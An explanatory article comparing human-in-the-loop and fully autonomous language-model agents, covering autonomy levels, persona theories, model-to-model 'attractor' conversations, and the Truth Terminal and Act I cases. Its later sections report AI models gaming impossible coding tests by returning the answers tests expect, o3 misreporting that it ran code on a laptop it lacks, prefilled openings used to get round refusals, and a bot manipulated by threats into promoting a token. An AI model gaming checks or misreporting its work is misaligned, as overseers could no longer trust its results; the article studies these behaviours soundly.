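# Human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous language-model agents: how their behaviour differs and what each reveals

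## What separates a human-in-the-loop agent from a fully autonomous one?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and in most current versions images too, and produces text. If asked to announce a concert, it writes an announcement, but someone still has to send it out. A language-model agent is the same kind of model connected to tools, so that some of its output sends the email or changes the website. In a human-in-the-loop agent, the output takes effect only through a person or under a person's step-by-step supervision. A fully autonomous agent acts through its own interfaces, and no person selects or approves the individual steps.

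The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two companies' current definitions. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises the person's absence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition is the best suited to comparing human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous agents because it leaves open how much a person is involved in those actions.

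### From text to action

A model becomes an agent when it runs inside a scaffold, also called a harness. This program sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply contains, and calls the model again with the result. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness supplies file access, permission checks, memory, and the loop that chains actions together.

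The model acts through tool calls, which are pieces of structured output that the scaffold carries out as actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a page of developer documentation, gives an example that consists of the name "left_click" and the screen coordinates 640 and 60. The model produces only this short text in a fixed format, and ordinary software then performs the click.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out the whole cycle in five steps, none of which needs a person. The developer's program sends the model a task, inspects the call the model returns, runs its actions in order, captures the new state of the screen and sends that to the model, then repeats until the model stops issuing calls.

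Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the same loop in the notation of intelligent-agent theory. At step t the computer is in some state, and the model receives only a partial view of it, the observation oₜ. From that observation, the user's instruction i and the history hₜ of earlier observations and actions, the model produces the next action aₜ:

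aₜ ~ π( · | oₜ, i, hₜ)

The policy π is here the language model. The sign ~ marks a random draw, so the same inputs can lead to a different action on a second run. ("Choose" and "decide", said of a model, are shorthand for this computation. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products, attach the same caution to their own wording.)

Scaffolds shorten the history an agent sees because a long run of screenshots takes a lot of compute to process and may not fit in the model's context window. Some of the designs that Sager and colleagues reviewed kept only the past actions, some kept the last two screenshots, and some replaced old observations with a written summary. An agent may therefore seem forgetful because of how its scaffold was designed.

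### What the model can see and reach

An agent's interface determines what it can observe and what it can do. In a shell, which is a text interface for running commands, the model sees only the output of its commands and the contents of the files it opens. It can run programs and change or delete files, as far as its account's permissions allow.

In a browser, the scaffold often gives the model the page's underlying text, either the HTML code or an "accessibility tree" that labels each button and field. The model then acts by naming an element, such as the button labelled "search". This works well on tidy pages, but Sager and colleagues suspect that it breaks easily on real ones, where labels may be missing or inconsistent.

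Screen control is the most general of the interfaces because it works with almost any program that has a window. The model receives a screenshot and replies with clicks at coordinates or text to type. Anthropic's set-up consists of a virtual display, a light Linux desktop, applications such as Firefox and LibreOffice, code that translates the model's requests into operations, and the loop program. However, a screenshot shows only what is in front on the screen. In most of the designs Sager and colleagues surveyed, the scaffold took a screenshot only after an action, so the model does not see a message that arrives while it is taking no actions.

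An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. A single call such as "send_email" replaces many clicks, and the reply becomes the model's next observation. Someone has to build the call first, and the model receives only the information the call returns.

These differences affect results. ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* cites tests on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, in which the same model's success rate varied widely with the prompt and with how the scaffold represented the screen.

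A chat window is an example of what *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls a "mediated" environment, where the system can influence the outside world only through people who interpret its output, decide about it or act on it. Such a system can still have a large impact. On the paper's scale of potential impact, which runs from 0 to 5, a system with comprehensive influence through people scores 4, the same as one with intermediate influence over physical objects. The paper's other two categories are simulated and physical environments. An agent that edits a live website by itself does not fit well into any of the three, which is a real gap given how much agents now do online.

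### Where a person can stand

Each term in the formula above is also a place where a person can come in. The operator, meaning whoever sets up or runs the agent, may do any of the following:

- Set the goal, which supplies the instruction i.
- Write the character prompt, a standing text that gives the model a name, a manner and perhaps a set of aims. The character that results is the simulated agent, as distinct from the model that produces it.
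- Choose what the model sees: which files to attach, which messages to paste in, what to keep in memory between runs.
- Select among outputs, for instance by asking for five drafts and keeping one. This is curation.
- Copy text out of the chat and into the world, with or without changes.
- Answer approval prompts, each of which holds back one proposed action until the operator allows it.
- Interrupt a run to stop or redirect it.
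- Read the log afterwards, which changes nothing in the run that produced it.

One person often holds several of these positions at once. If the person does nothing, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that can only be interrupted carries on. Anthropic argues that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. The model can also bring the person back in by stopping to ask a question.

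Some of these positions do not appear in the technical record. Anthropic can analyse the tool calls that pass through its API, but it warns that an agent that looks autonomous in that data may have a human reviewer downstream.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and it cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For language-model agents it adopts the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (They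 reserve "operator" for the user at the lowest level. In the wider sense, every level has an operator.)

One example, meant to show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, keeps the model, tools and request constant and varies only the user's role. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user does the planning. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request, and completes lines of code, but it takes no action until the user calls on it or approves. At level 2 the user and agent share the planning and the work. The agent drafts a list of steps and the user edits it. The agent then does some of the steps, for example reading reports while the user analyses the data. The user can still take over the agent's work at any time.

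At level 3, the user may no longer be able to edit the output or take control directly. The agent leads, and asks the user which literature to explore more deeply or whether a reference is reliable. The user can still comment, pause the run and request changes.

Level 3 and level 4 agents ask the user different kinds of questions. A level 3 agent writing a report may ask what it should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format, such as a casual document in bullet points, and asks only for a yes or no. The level 4 agent contacts the user when it lacks a password, cannot get past a failure, or needs approval for a consequential action. A level 5 agent makes no requests, and the user can only watch the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

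The upper levels are not sharply distinct. Feng and colleagues say that a level 5 agent that earns money alone poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. Their proposed test for assigning levels also doesn't quite match their definition of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds human involvement until the agent passes some threshold of success, and assigns the level from the amount of help it needed. Passing unaided shows that an agent can work alone, but the paper defines autonomy by whether its developers designed it to.

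### One announcement, two arrangements

Suppose the secretary of an amateur choir wants to announce a spring concert by email and on the choir's website. In the first arrangement, she pastes the date, the venue and last year's announcement into a chat window and asks for three drafts. She picks one, edits it, then emails and posts it herself. In the second, she gives an agent access to an email account, the choir's address book and the website, writes a one-line instruction, and leaves it to do the work unsupervised.

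| Decision | Human-in-the-loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| To hold a concert and announce it | Secretary | Secretary |
| The name and tone the model writes in | Secretary | Secretary, in a standing prompt |
| Which accounts and tools are available | Secretary | Secretary |
| Which facts the model sees | Secretary | Secretary grants access; model picks what to open |
| Wording of the announcement | Model drafts, secretary edits | Model |
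| Which draft to keep | Secretary | Model, if it writes more than one |
| Who receives the email | Secretary | Model, from the address book |
| When to send it, and whether to send a reminder | Secretary | Model |
| Where it goes on the website, and what it replaces | Secretary | Model |
| Whether to check the date and the links first | Secretary | Model |
| What to do if the login fails | Secretary | Model |
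| How to answer replies | Secretary, perhaps from a new draft | Model |
| When the job is finished | Secretary | Model, or a step limit in the scaffold |

The email could be identical in both cases. Most of the difference is in the later rows of the table, in details that a reader of the email would hardly think of as decisions: the recipients, the timing, and the old page that the new one overwrites.

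On Feng's scale, the chat version is at level 1 and the unattended version is at level 5. Adding an approval prompt before each email would lower the unattended version to level 4. The model would still propose the wording, recipients and time, and the secretary could only approve or reject each proposal based on what the prompt displayed. In the chat window, she could choose among three drafts and make her own edits.

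Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies a similar method to real work. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, sorted them into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This count treats all decisions as equal, but in the choir's case the first row of the table matters more than the next several together.

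### A matter of degree, in several dimensions

Few real products fit a single level on the scale. Staufer and colleagues, who surveyed the market at the end of 2025, placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and the browser agent Perplexity Comet at levels 4 to 5. A single chat product could range from plain conversation at level 1 to a "deep research" mode at level 3 or above, so users might not expect a given request to trigger real actions.

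An agent's tools do not determine its level of autonomy either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, says autonomy depends on how someone configures the system. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background, unwatched, with only a calculator. It has high autonomy but can do very little, while an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback can do much more with less autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately from how much an agent can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Autonomy itself may also be more than one thing. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats it as continuous and dependent on several factors, including self-direction, self-sufficiency and the setting in which the agent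 runs.

An agent's autonomy can also differ between setup and deployment. Business software often lets an employee build an agent by hand and then leave it to run. In HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined closely, a user sets up the agent at levels 1 to 3, filling in prompt templates and deciding which actions need approval. Once deployed, the agent can start by itself when a database record changes and proceed at level 5. Someone who saw only the deployed agent would see no human involvement, although a person had written much of what it was following.

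An older, stricter definition of autonomy also considers what people wrote for the agent beforehand. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns itself. By this definition, the choir's unattended agent is only partly autonomous. It chose every action, including whom to write to and when, but its goal came from the secretary, as did the name and tone it wrote in. If she had also given it a file of notes about past concerts, part of its memory would have come from her too.

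## What is a simulated agent, and what shapes its behaviour?

A simulated agent is a character that a model writes as, and it is distinct from the model. Suppose the choir secretary's standing prompt tells the model to write as Robin, a cheerful volunteer. People who answer the emails will think Robin wrote them, and some may take Robin to be the model. But with a different prompt, the same model would write as a gloomy treasurer a minute later. Theories differ over how much of a character like Robin comes from the prompt and how much from the model's training. The difference starts to matter once the secretary stops reading the emails as the model writes them.

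### Characters in a text predictor

A model's training begins with a stage of pure prediction, pre-training. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training lowers its log-loss, which for a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token, whether or not the sentence is true. To generate text, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the document, and runs the model again on the longer document.

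In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous janus (2022) calls a model that runs in this loop a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but if she fails, we attribute the failure to her rather than to the laws. Likewise, janus argues, beliefs and goals belong to the characters, and the model is only the rule that determines how the text continues. The model can simulate two characters with opposite aims in one scene and drop both when the scene ends. A good predictor can produce a character with any goal, and with any level of skill up to its own.

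For example, the post *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a DeepSeek base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training. The prompt was a single line announcing a conversation between a human and a named AI assistant. The model wrote both sides, so the human was as much a simulated character as the assistant. It did this 50 times for each of three assistants, including GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when the model's training data ended.

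After pre-training, developers adjust the model according to how good its answers are, often by reinforcement learning. This weakens the simulator view, because janus's argument that the model has no stake in the story depends on pre-training never judging its output by the consequences. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports a test that counts against pure prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a human's unfinished message about flipping a coin to decide the model's next task, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, the base model behind it typically stayed near even odds.

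A defender of the simulator view can answer that the assistant's preferences have spread to the other characters, but the underlying model is still a simulator. One observation gives this some support. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem. So the strict version of the view is wrong about current models, but its distinction between character and model still holds.

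### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose that people keep using words such as "believes" and "wants" for chatbots, but understand them as describing a role the chatbot is playing. They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model need not settle on one. If the player asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. On this account, the model similarly maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the dialogue continues.

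One objection to the role-play account is that a role needs a player. In *Simulators*, janus had already raised it against the writer Gwern's remark that long-time users come to see GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. An agent that cared about predicting text should try to make the text easier to predict, and should resist being switched off. Pre-training gives no reason to expect either. Shanahan and colleagues reply, in effect, that their account needs no player because there is only role play, with no truer voice beneath it, so the two accounts are closer than their names suggest. The role-play paper adds a practical warning about agents with tools. If a chatbot tricks someone into sending money, that person has lost real money, even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

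### One assistant character

Marks and colleagues accept that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training. They argue that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits largely explain how an AI product behaves.

Their best evidence comes from odd side effects of training. A model trained to slip insecure code into its answers may also start to express a wish to harm people. On the persona view, this happens because the model takes on the character its training answers suggest, and someone who writes insecure code without being asked is plausibly malicious. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, writing it is not a sign of malice, and the broader change does not appear.

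The selected persona need not be very human-like. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as collections of correlated tendencies. This definition is easier to defend but supports fewer predictions.

In a rival picture, the "masked shoggoth", the model is an alien creature with goals of its own, and the Assistant is its mask. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned Go without any human games. A milder possibility is a "router" that switches between characters. A router trained to keep users engaged could serve that goal even if none of its characters had it. Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what a network already has, and that an existing ability to model people is convenient to reuse. They also point to cases like the cat poem, where the model shows no sign of a plan outside its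 chat format. They admit they are unsure how complete their account is. Developers did far more post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues write that their account has not become a weaker guide, but this is their intuition, and they work at the company that makes the model.

### What the model reads at each turn

The formula for an agent's loop, aₜ ~ π( · | oₜ, i, hₜ), also shows where the influences on its character enter. Training shapes the policy π, the instruction i can include the character prompt, and every other influence enters through the latest observation oₜ and the history hₜ.

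Training ends before Robin exists, but it gives the model its associations with names and roles. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. The model then answered in German when a prompt told it to respond as Pangolin. Similarly, Robin's prompt describes a "cheerful volunteer", and the model uses exclamation marks because it learned in training to associate them with that role.

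Once Robin has written something, the scaffold feeds it back to the model as earlier text. If a reply opens with a promise to help, the model is more likely to continue helpfully, even with a request it would normally refuse. People exploit this to get around refusals by writing the opening themselves.

Human turns give the model facts it did not have, such as a change of venue, and they can pull Robin back to the job or away from it. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. Some emotional conversations moved models away from the assistant end of this axis.

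Tool results also bring in outside information, which affects how an agent behaves as well as what it knows. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, it sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time. Stored memory is text that the scaffold saves from one run and inserts into another. If Robin wrote that text, an early mistake in it can look like an established fact weeks later.

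In a chat, about half the messages come from a person. After the secretary hands over the job and leaves, nearly all the new text is either the model's own output or a machine's response to it, apart from what people have written in the emails and web pages the agent opens. These two sources affect the character differently. A website rejects a wrong password even when a successful login would suit the story, whereas the model's own earlier text tends to make similar text more likely.

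### What the views predict once the person leaves

If the simulator view is right, little besides the text so far keeps the character stable. Different openings should lead to different characters, and the model may drift into writing someone else's part, including the absent human's. The role-play account has similar implications, and suggests that repeated runs from an identical opening should diverge as each settles on a different part. Persona selection instead implies that the Assistant should stay recognisable across topics and repeated runs, and that the behaviour it settles into should depend on the model's training. On the shoggoth view, a model has less reason to keep up the Assistant character when there is nobody to please, so new and consistent goals should appear.

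### Two models and no person

When two copies of a model talk to each other, there is no operator in the conversation and no computer for them to use. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and let them exchange messages. The card's word counts cover 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

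In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, with Sanskrit, emoji, or messages that were mostly blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that nobody had trained the model for it. An attractor is a condition that a process tends to settle into from many starting points. In automated safety tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions also reached this state within 50 turns.

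When the researchers allowed the instances to end the conversation, the instances stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed philosophy and expressed thanks, but they usually hadn't reached the mysticism. The later stages therefore depended on a set-up that kept calling the model after it would have stopped, which limits what we can learn from the result about a character left to itself.

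Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, suggests that training for friendliness and open-mindedness gave Claude a slightly hippie character, and that when two copies talk, each picks up the other's leaning and returns a little more of it. If the leaning grew by a tenth each turn, a rate invented here for illustration, it would roughly double in seven turns and be about 17 times as strong after 30. A bias too small to notice in an ordinary chat could therefore dominate a long one.

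If that is right, models with different training should end up behaving differently, and they do. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations for each of several models, each opening with a variant of the same instruction.

| Model | What the conversations were about, or how they ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness the main topic in 72% |
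| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss in 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Consciousness the main topic in under 5%; 57% ended in exchanges of single emoji |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty the main topic in 50%; 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end |

The bliss state no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. The models had the same instructions, so the differences between them must come largely from their training, as persona selection implies. According to the card, these differences may not amount to personalities, because they could be trained habits of style.

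Conversations between other companies' models have their own end points. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that drifted into product design and polished successive versions of a "Growth Contract". Each asked the other for personal details that neither had, because there was no user. Both copies seem to have stayed in the Assistant role anyway.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested the idea more systematically, with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then compared where debates between copies of the same model ended. Each model's separation score divides the average squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own end points. Every model scored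 above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which they take as a sign that different models' debates end in separate regions.

That threshold is too easy to pass. Write μ for the centre of a model's end points, and the average squared distance works out as

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Dividing by W(A) always gives a score of at least 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2, so the low scores are weak evidence. The paper has stronger evidence that debates began in a shared region and then diverged by model, and that selected debates repeated with three random seeds finished in similar places. The pattern also held when the models were neutral discussants. These results count against the idea that each rerun settles on a different role.

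The other speaker still affects how an agent behaves. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Pairing different models doesn't reliably prevent repetition either. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), a mixed pair fell into repetition within 25 turns for 35 of 50 opening sentences.

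The simulator view best explains the unusual cases in which the model starts writing a different character. In a discussion of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the experimenter shows an instance of Opus that claimed to have been the human facilitator all along, but admitted to being Claude when asked directly. He had seen this only once. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal test, found one model that permanently dropped the assistant's identity and took on the role of a grateful user. Both cases are too rare to overturn the general pattern, in which a character specific to the model persists or decays in its own way.

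Anthropic found that the conversations lacked direction and showed no sign of secret goals. Some pairs invented a small task, but it faded within a few turns. This is only weak evidence against the shoggoth view, since there was nothing to gain in these conversations. The models may also have treated the conversations as observed. In the informal test, two instances of Opus 4.6 addressed "whoever set this up" and said they hoped that person had enjoyed the show.

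We also can't attribute the drift to the absence of a person alone, because there was no task either. In one test in Anthropic's card, a user was present but repeatedly sent only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, Mythos Preview began telling stories with recurring casts of animals. The stories grew for 50 to 100 turns and eventually shrank to single emoji or a "hi". A person who adds no information seems to keep the model in character about as poorly as another copy of the model does.

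### An imagined computer and a real one

A model can simulate a command line as easily as a person. If a user asks it to act as a computer terminal and types the command that lists the files in the choir's website folder, it will print a plausible list. If the next command opens "concert.html", the file will probably exist and contain something about a concert. *Simulators* calls this lazy rendering, in which the model fills in details only when the text calls for them.

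In the notation of the agent loop, an imagined terminal draws the next observation from the same model that produced the action:

oₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | hₜ, aₜ)

With a real terminal, the computer produces the next observation from its actual state, which the model did not write and may be wrong about. If the file is missing, the scaffold returns an error, and Robin has to continue from there. A model imagining a terminal can write errors too, but only where an error is a likely next line.

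A model can imagine a computer while claiming to report on a real one. Chowdhury and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro, which did not exist. It also blamed a wrong number on a mistake in copying it by hand from the screen. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing on human characters, who own laptops and make copying errors. Without a tool log, someone reading the transcript would find it hard to tell the invented story from a real mistake.

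Real feedback can keep a character working for a long time. Claude Mythos Preview, which could not finish a conversation with itself, also helped Anthropic's reliability engineers set up a model in an unfamiliar production environment. It worked step by step, fixing each error by checking other environments, earlier code changes, and the documentation. The comparison between the two cases is not controlled, because the engineers supplied a clear goal as well as a computer.

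But an error message does not determine how the character will respond to it. For the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic built coding tasks that were impossible because of a hidden fault, such as a bug in the test. The model worked in a sandbox (an isolated computer) that accepted every action automatically. Opus 4 gamed the task in 51% of cases, for example by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. When Anthropic added an instruction stressing a general solution, the rate fell to 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 51% to 7%. The same instruction did not lower the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which went from 78% to 80%, so how much an absent operator's instructions affect a run depends on the model.

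## What does a person add by selecting and passing on a model's words?

A person can shape a model's public output without writing any of it, by choosing which drafts to keep and where to send them. Readers usually see only the drafts the person kept. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that drew a large following on the social network X in 2024 and was called the first AI millionaire in many headlines. Most of what made it famous went through its operator.

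### How Andy Ayrey made Truth Terminal

Helm reported in The Information that Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer who lives in rural New Zealand. In March 2024 he connected two instances of Claude 3 Opus and began publishing their conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on LessWrong, his script invited the instances to explore freely, gave them a "safeword", and promised that he would step in if things became dangerous, though he never did. The news site Pirate Wires counts 9,000 conversations. In about a third of them, the instances arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism, much like the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic described a year later. In one conversation, they invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web.

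Nobody steered those conversations, but Ayrey selected some on the goatse theme and wrote a half-joking research paper about them with another instance of Claude. He then fine-tuned Llama 70B, an openly available model from Meta, by continuing its training on a small collection of text. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the collection was perhaps 500 megabytes.

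Accounts of what the training data contained differ. The LessWrong reconstruction lists about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations, plus the paper. Pirate Wires reports that Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude, but a coding error filled the training data with things he had said that made Claude refuse, so the copy learned mostly from Ayrey at his most provocative. In both accounts, the character's crudeness comes largely from the choice of training text, whether Ayrey included that text deliberately or by mistake.

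### The program around the model

Truth Terminal first posted on X on 17 June 2024. Its scaffold showed the model a pseudo-terminal, a text window that resembled a command line and included a command for posting. It also included a standing reminder that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and should always return to Twitter. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), a translated transcript of a podcast by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, adds that Ayrey gave the model a memory and let it read replies to its posts. Anyone on X could therefore, by replying, add to the history from which the model wrote its next post.

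Some of the model's tools began as fiction. By Andreessen's account, the model wrote as if it had an external brain connected to the internet, with a bitcoin wallet inside. Ayrey read the description, liked the idea and started building it, including the wallet.

### Who did the posting?

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, the summary of their podcast, called the bot of that name an autonomous chatbot that generated its content independently. X users wrote in a correction from 20 October 2024, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), that the bot writes its own content and its human creator curates and posts it.

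Ayrey's description is close to theirs. "I select branches on this", he told Agnew, explaining that he finds the salient parts, generates continuations and works towards "branches of novelty". He also told Pirate Wires that he didn't let the bot tweet some material. But IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in a crypto encyclopedia, reports that he has given assurances that the bot writes its tweets without his intervention.

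These statements can all be true, because a model can write every word on an account whose operator chose every post. The phrase "writes its own tweets" describes only the writing. The statements don't show how many drafts Ayrey rejected, or whether he supervised the account as closely in June as in October.

### The money

Ayrey posted an image of what the model said it would do with $5 million, which caught Andreessen's attention, according to the LessWrong reconstruction. The bot had only a few dozen followers at the time. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that in the exchange that followed, the bot asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin in July. The money went to Ayrey's wallet, and Andreessen acknowledged on the podcast that paying the bot in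 effect meant paying Ayrey. The bot then spent $1,000 of the grant on an image generator sold by Ayrey, who was also looking after the bot's money.

The larger sums came in October, from a memecoin, a cryptocurrency with no use beyond the joke it is named after. The reconstruction gives the timing:

- At 10:11 pm on 10 October, the bot posted about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus".
- At 11:17 pm, a crypto enthusiast sent it a link to a new coin of nearly the same name, GOAT, which an anonymous developer had created.
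- At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and would buy some.
- At 1:28 am, the bot said that it did.

Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called this an "apparently independent choice". Within days the coin's market value was near $300 million, and it later peaked at $1.3 billion. Those figures are the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, so they far exceed what anyone could have withdrawn. The bot's wallet held a little over $500,000 that October. Much of this came from people who sent the bot coins hoping it would mention them.

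| Reported act of the AI | What the model contributed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ran its own X account | The text of the posts | Ayrey set up the account, selected posts and held some back |
| Raised $50,000 | A wish list and replies to Andreessen | Ayrey publicised its plans; Andreessen paid into Ayrey's wallet |
| Bought an image generator | The request, and later the image prompts | Ayrey built the tool and received the payment |
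| Launched GOAT | The name and the story behind it | An anonymous developer created the coin |
| Endorsed GOAT | The endorsement | Ayrey put the question to it |
| Became a millionaire | Posts that attracted attention | Strangers sent coins, traders bid up the price, Ayrey kept the wallet |

The case supports the claim that a model's text can move prices when a person relays it to a crowd already looking for the next coin to buy. This is narrower than the reconstruction's conclusion that AI can successfully manipulate markets. The model still played a meaningful part. The coin took its name from a post the model had made an hour before the coin appeared in its replies. Ayrey also told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through humour and stickiness, to act on its behalf. He said he was unsure whether the agent was in the model, in the ideas it spread, or in the bot he was steering.

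### Why Ayrey keeps control

Ayrey's stated reasons are mostly about the bot's immaturity and the people around it. He told Agnew that Truth Terminal "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler", and he was uneasy that so many people were making money from what he called a baby. The bot was also easy to manipulate. Traders bombarded it with messages, and it once promoted a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced its contact with crypto accounts.

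He treated the money separately. In posts that IQ.wiki quotes, he said he managed the bot's wallet, would pass it to a trust or similar body, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. In January 2025 he set up a foundation through which the bot can enter contracts with the help of human custodians. He saw a strong temptation to let the model trade by itself, but called that the least interesting part of the project.

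Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT tokens, which he had received as gifts, and promised not to trade on inside knowledge. Even if he behaved honestly, anyone explaining why the bot kept returning to a theme has to consider that the person choosing its posts had a financial stake in the token.

### Act I: several people and several models

In the same year, a developer known as ampdot ran Act I, a project in which it was much less clear who directed whom. According to ampdot's funding appeal on Manifund, people and models shared chat channels, and any member, human or model, could start a conversation or choose whom to answer. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B, along with base models that wrote as fictional or historical characters, such as the scientist François Arago. Three or four people typically took part each day, for hours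 at a time, and no loops between models ran unattended.

The appeal argues that the usual arrangement in AI research, where a researcher submits a fixed set of questions and an assistant answers them, is contrived and unlike the crowded settings where agents will work. This is partly right, because a model that only answers a questioner cannot show what it picks up from other speakers or what it does when two of them disagree. But people still built the bots in Act I and wrote their prompts, even though the project called its models coequal members.

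Some habits seemed to spread between models. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a request, other models began to refuse too, including base models that had not been trained to refuse. Some "jailbroken" agents, whose prompts had led them to drop their usual restrictions, instead became harder to sway after seeing and discussing Sonnet's refusals. Gemini picked up behaviour from the base models. Several characters running on Claude Opus began to describe themselves as one collective being, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they shared a model. When Llama 405B began producing apparent gibberish, the Arago character called on Opus to bring it back to coherence.

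These are observations without controls. Showing that Sonnet's refusals caused the others would require rerunning the same conversations with its refusals removed, or with a different model in its place, and counting the refusals in each version. The appeal gives no counts. A channel full of refusals would also make a base model likely to add another, regardless of who wrote them. The Opus characters may have recognised their own prose style, but we don't know how many of them never claimed a shared identity. Ko and Geiping's later experiments make the general idea more credible because they measured one model drawing others towards its habits over repeated debates, though they tested different models and a different habit.

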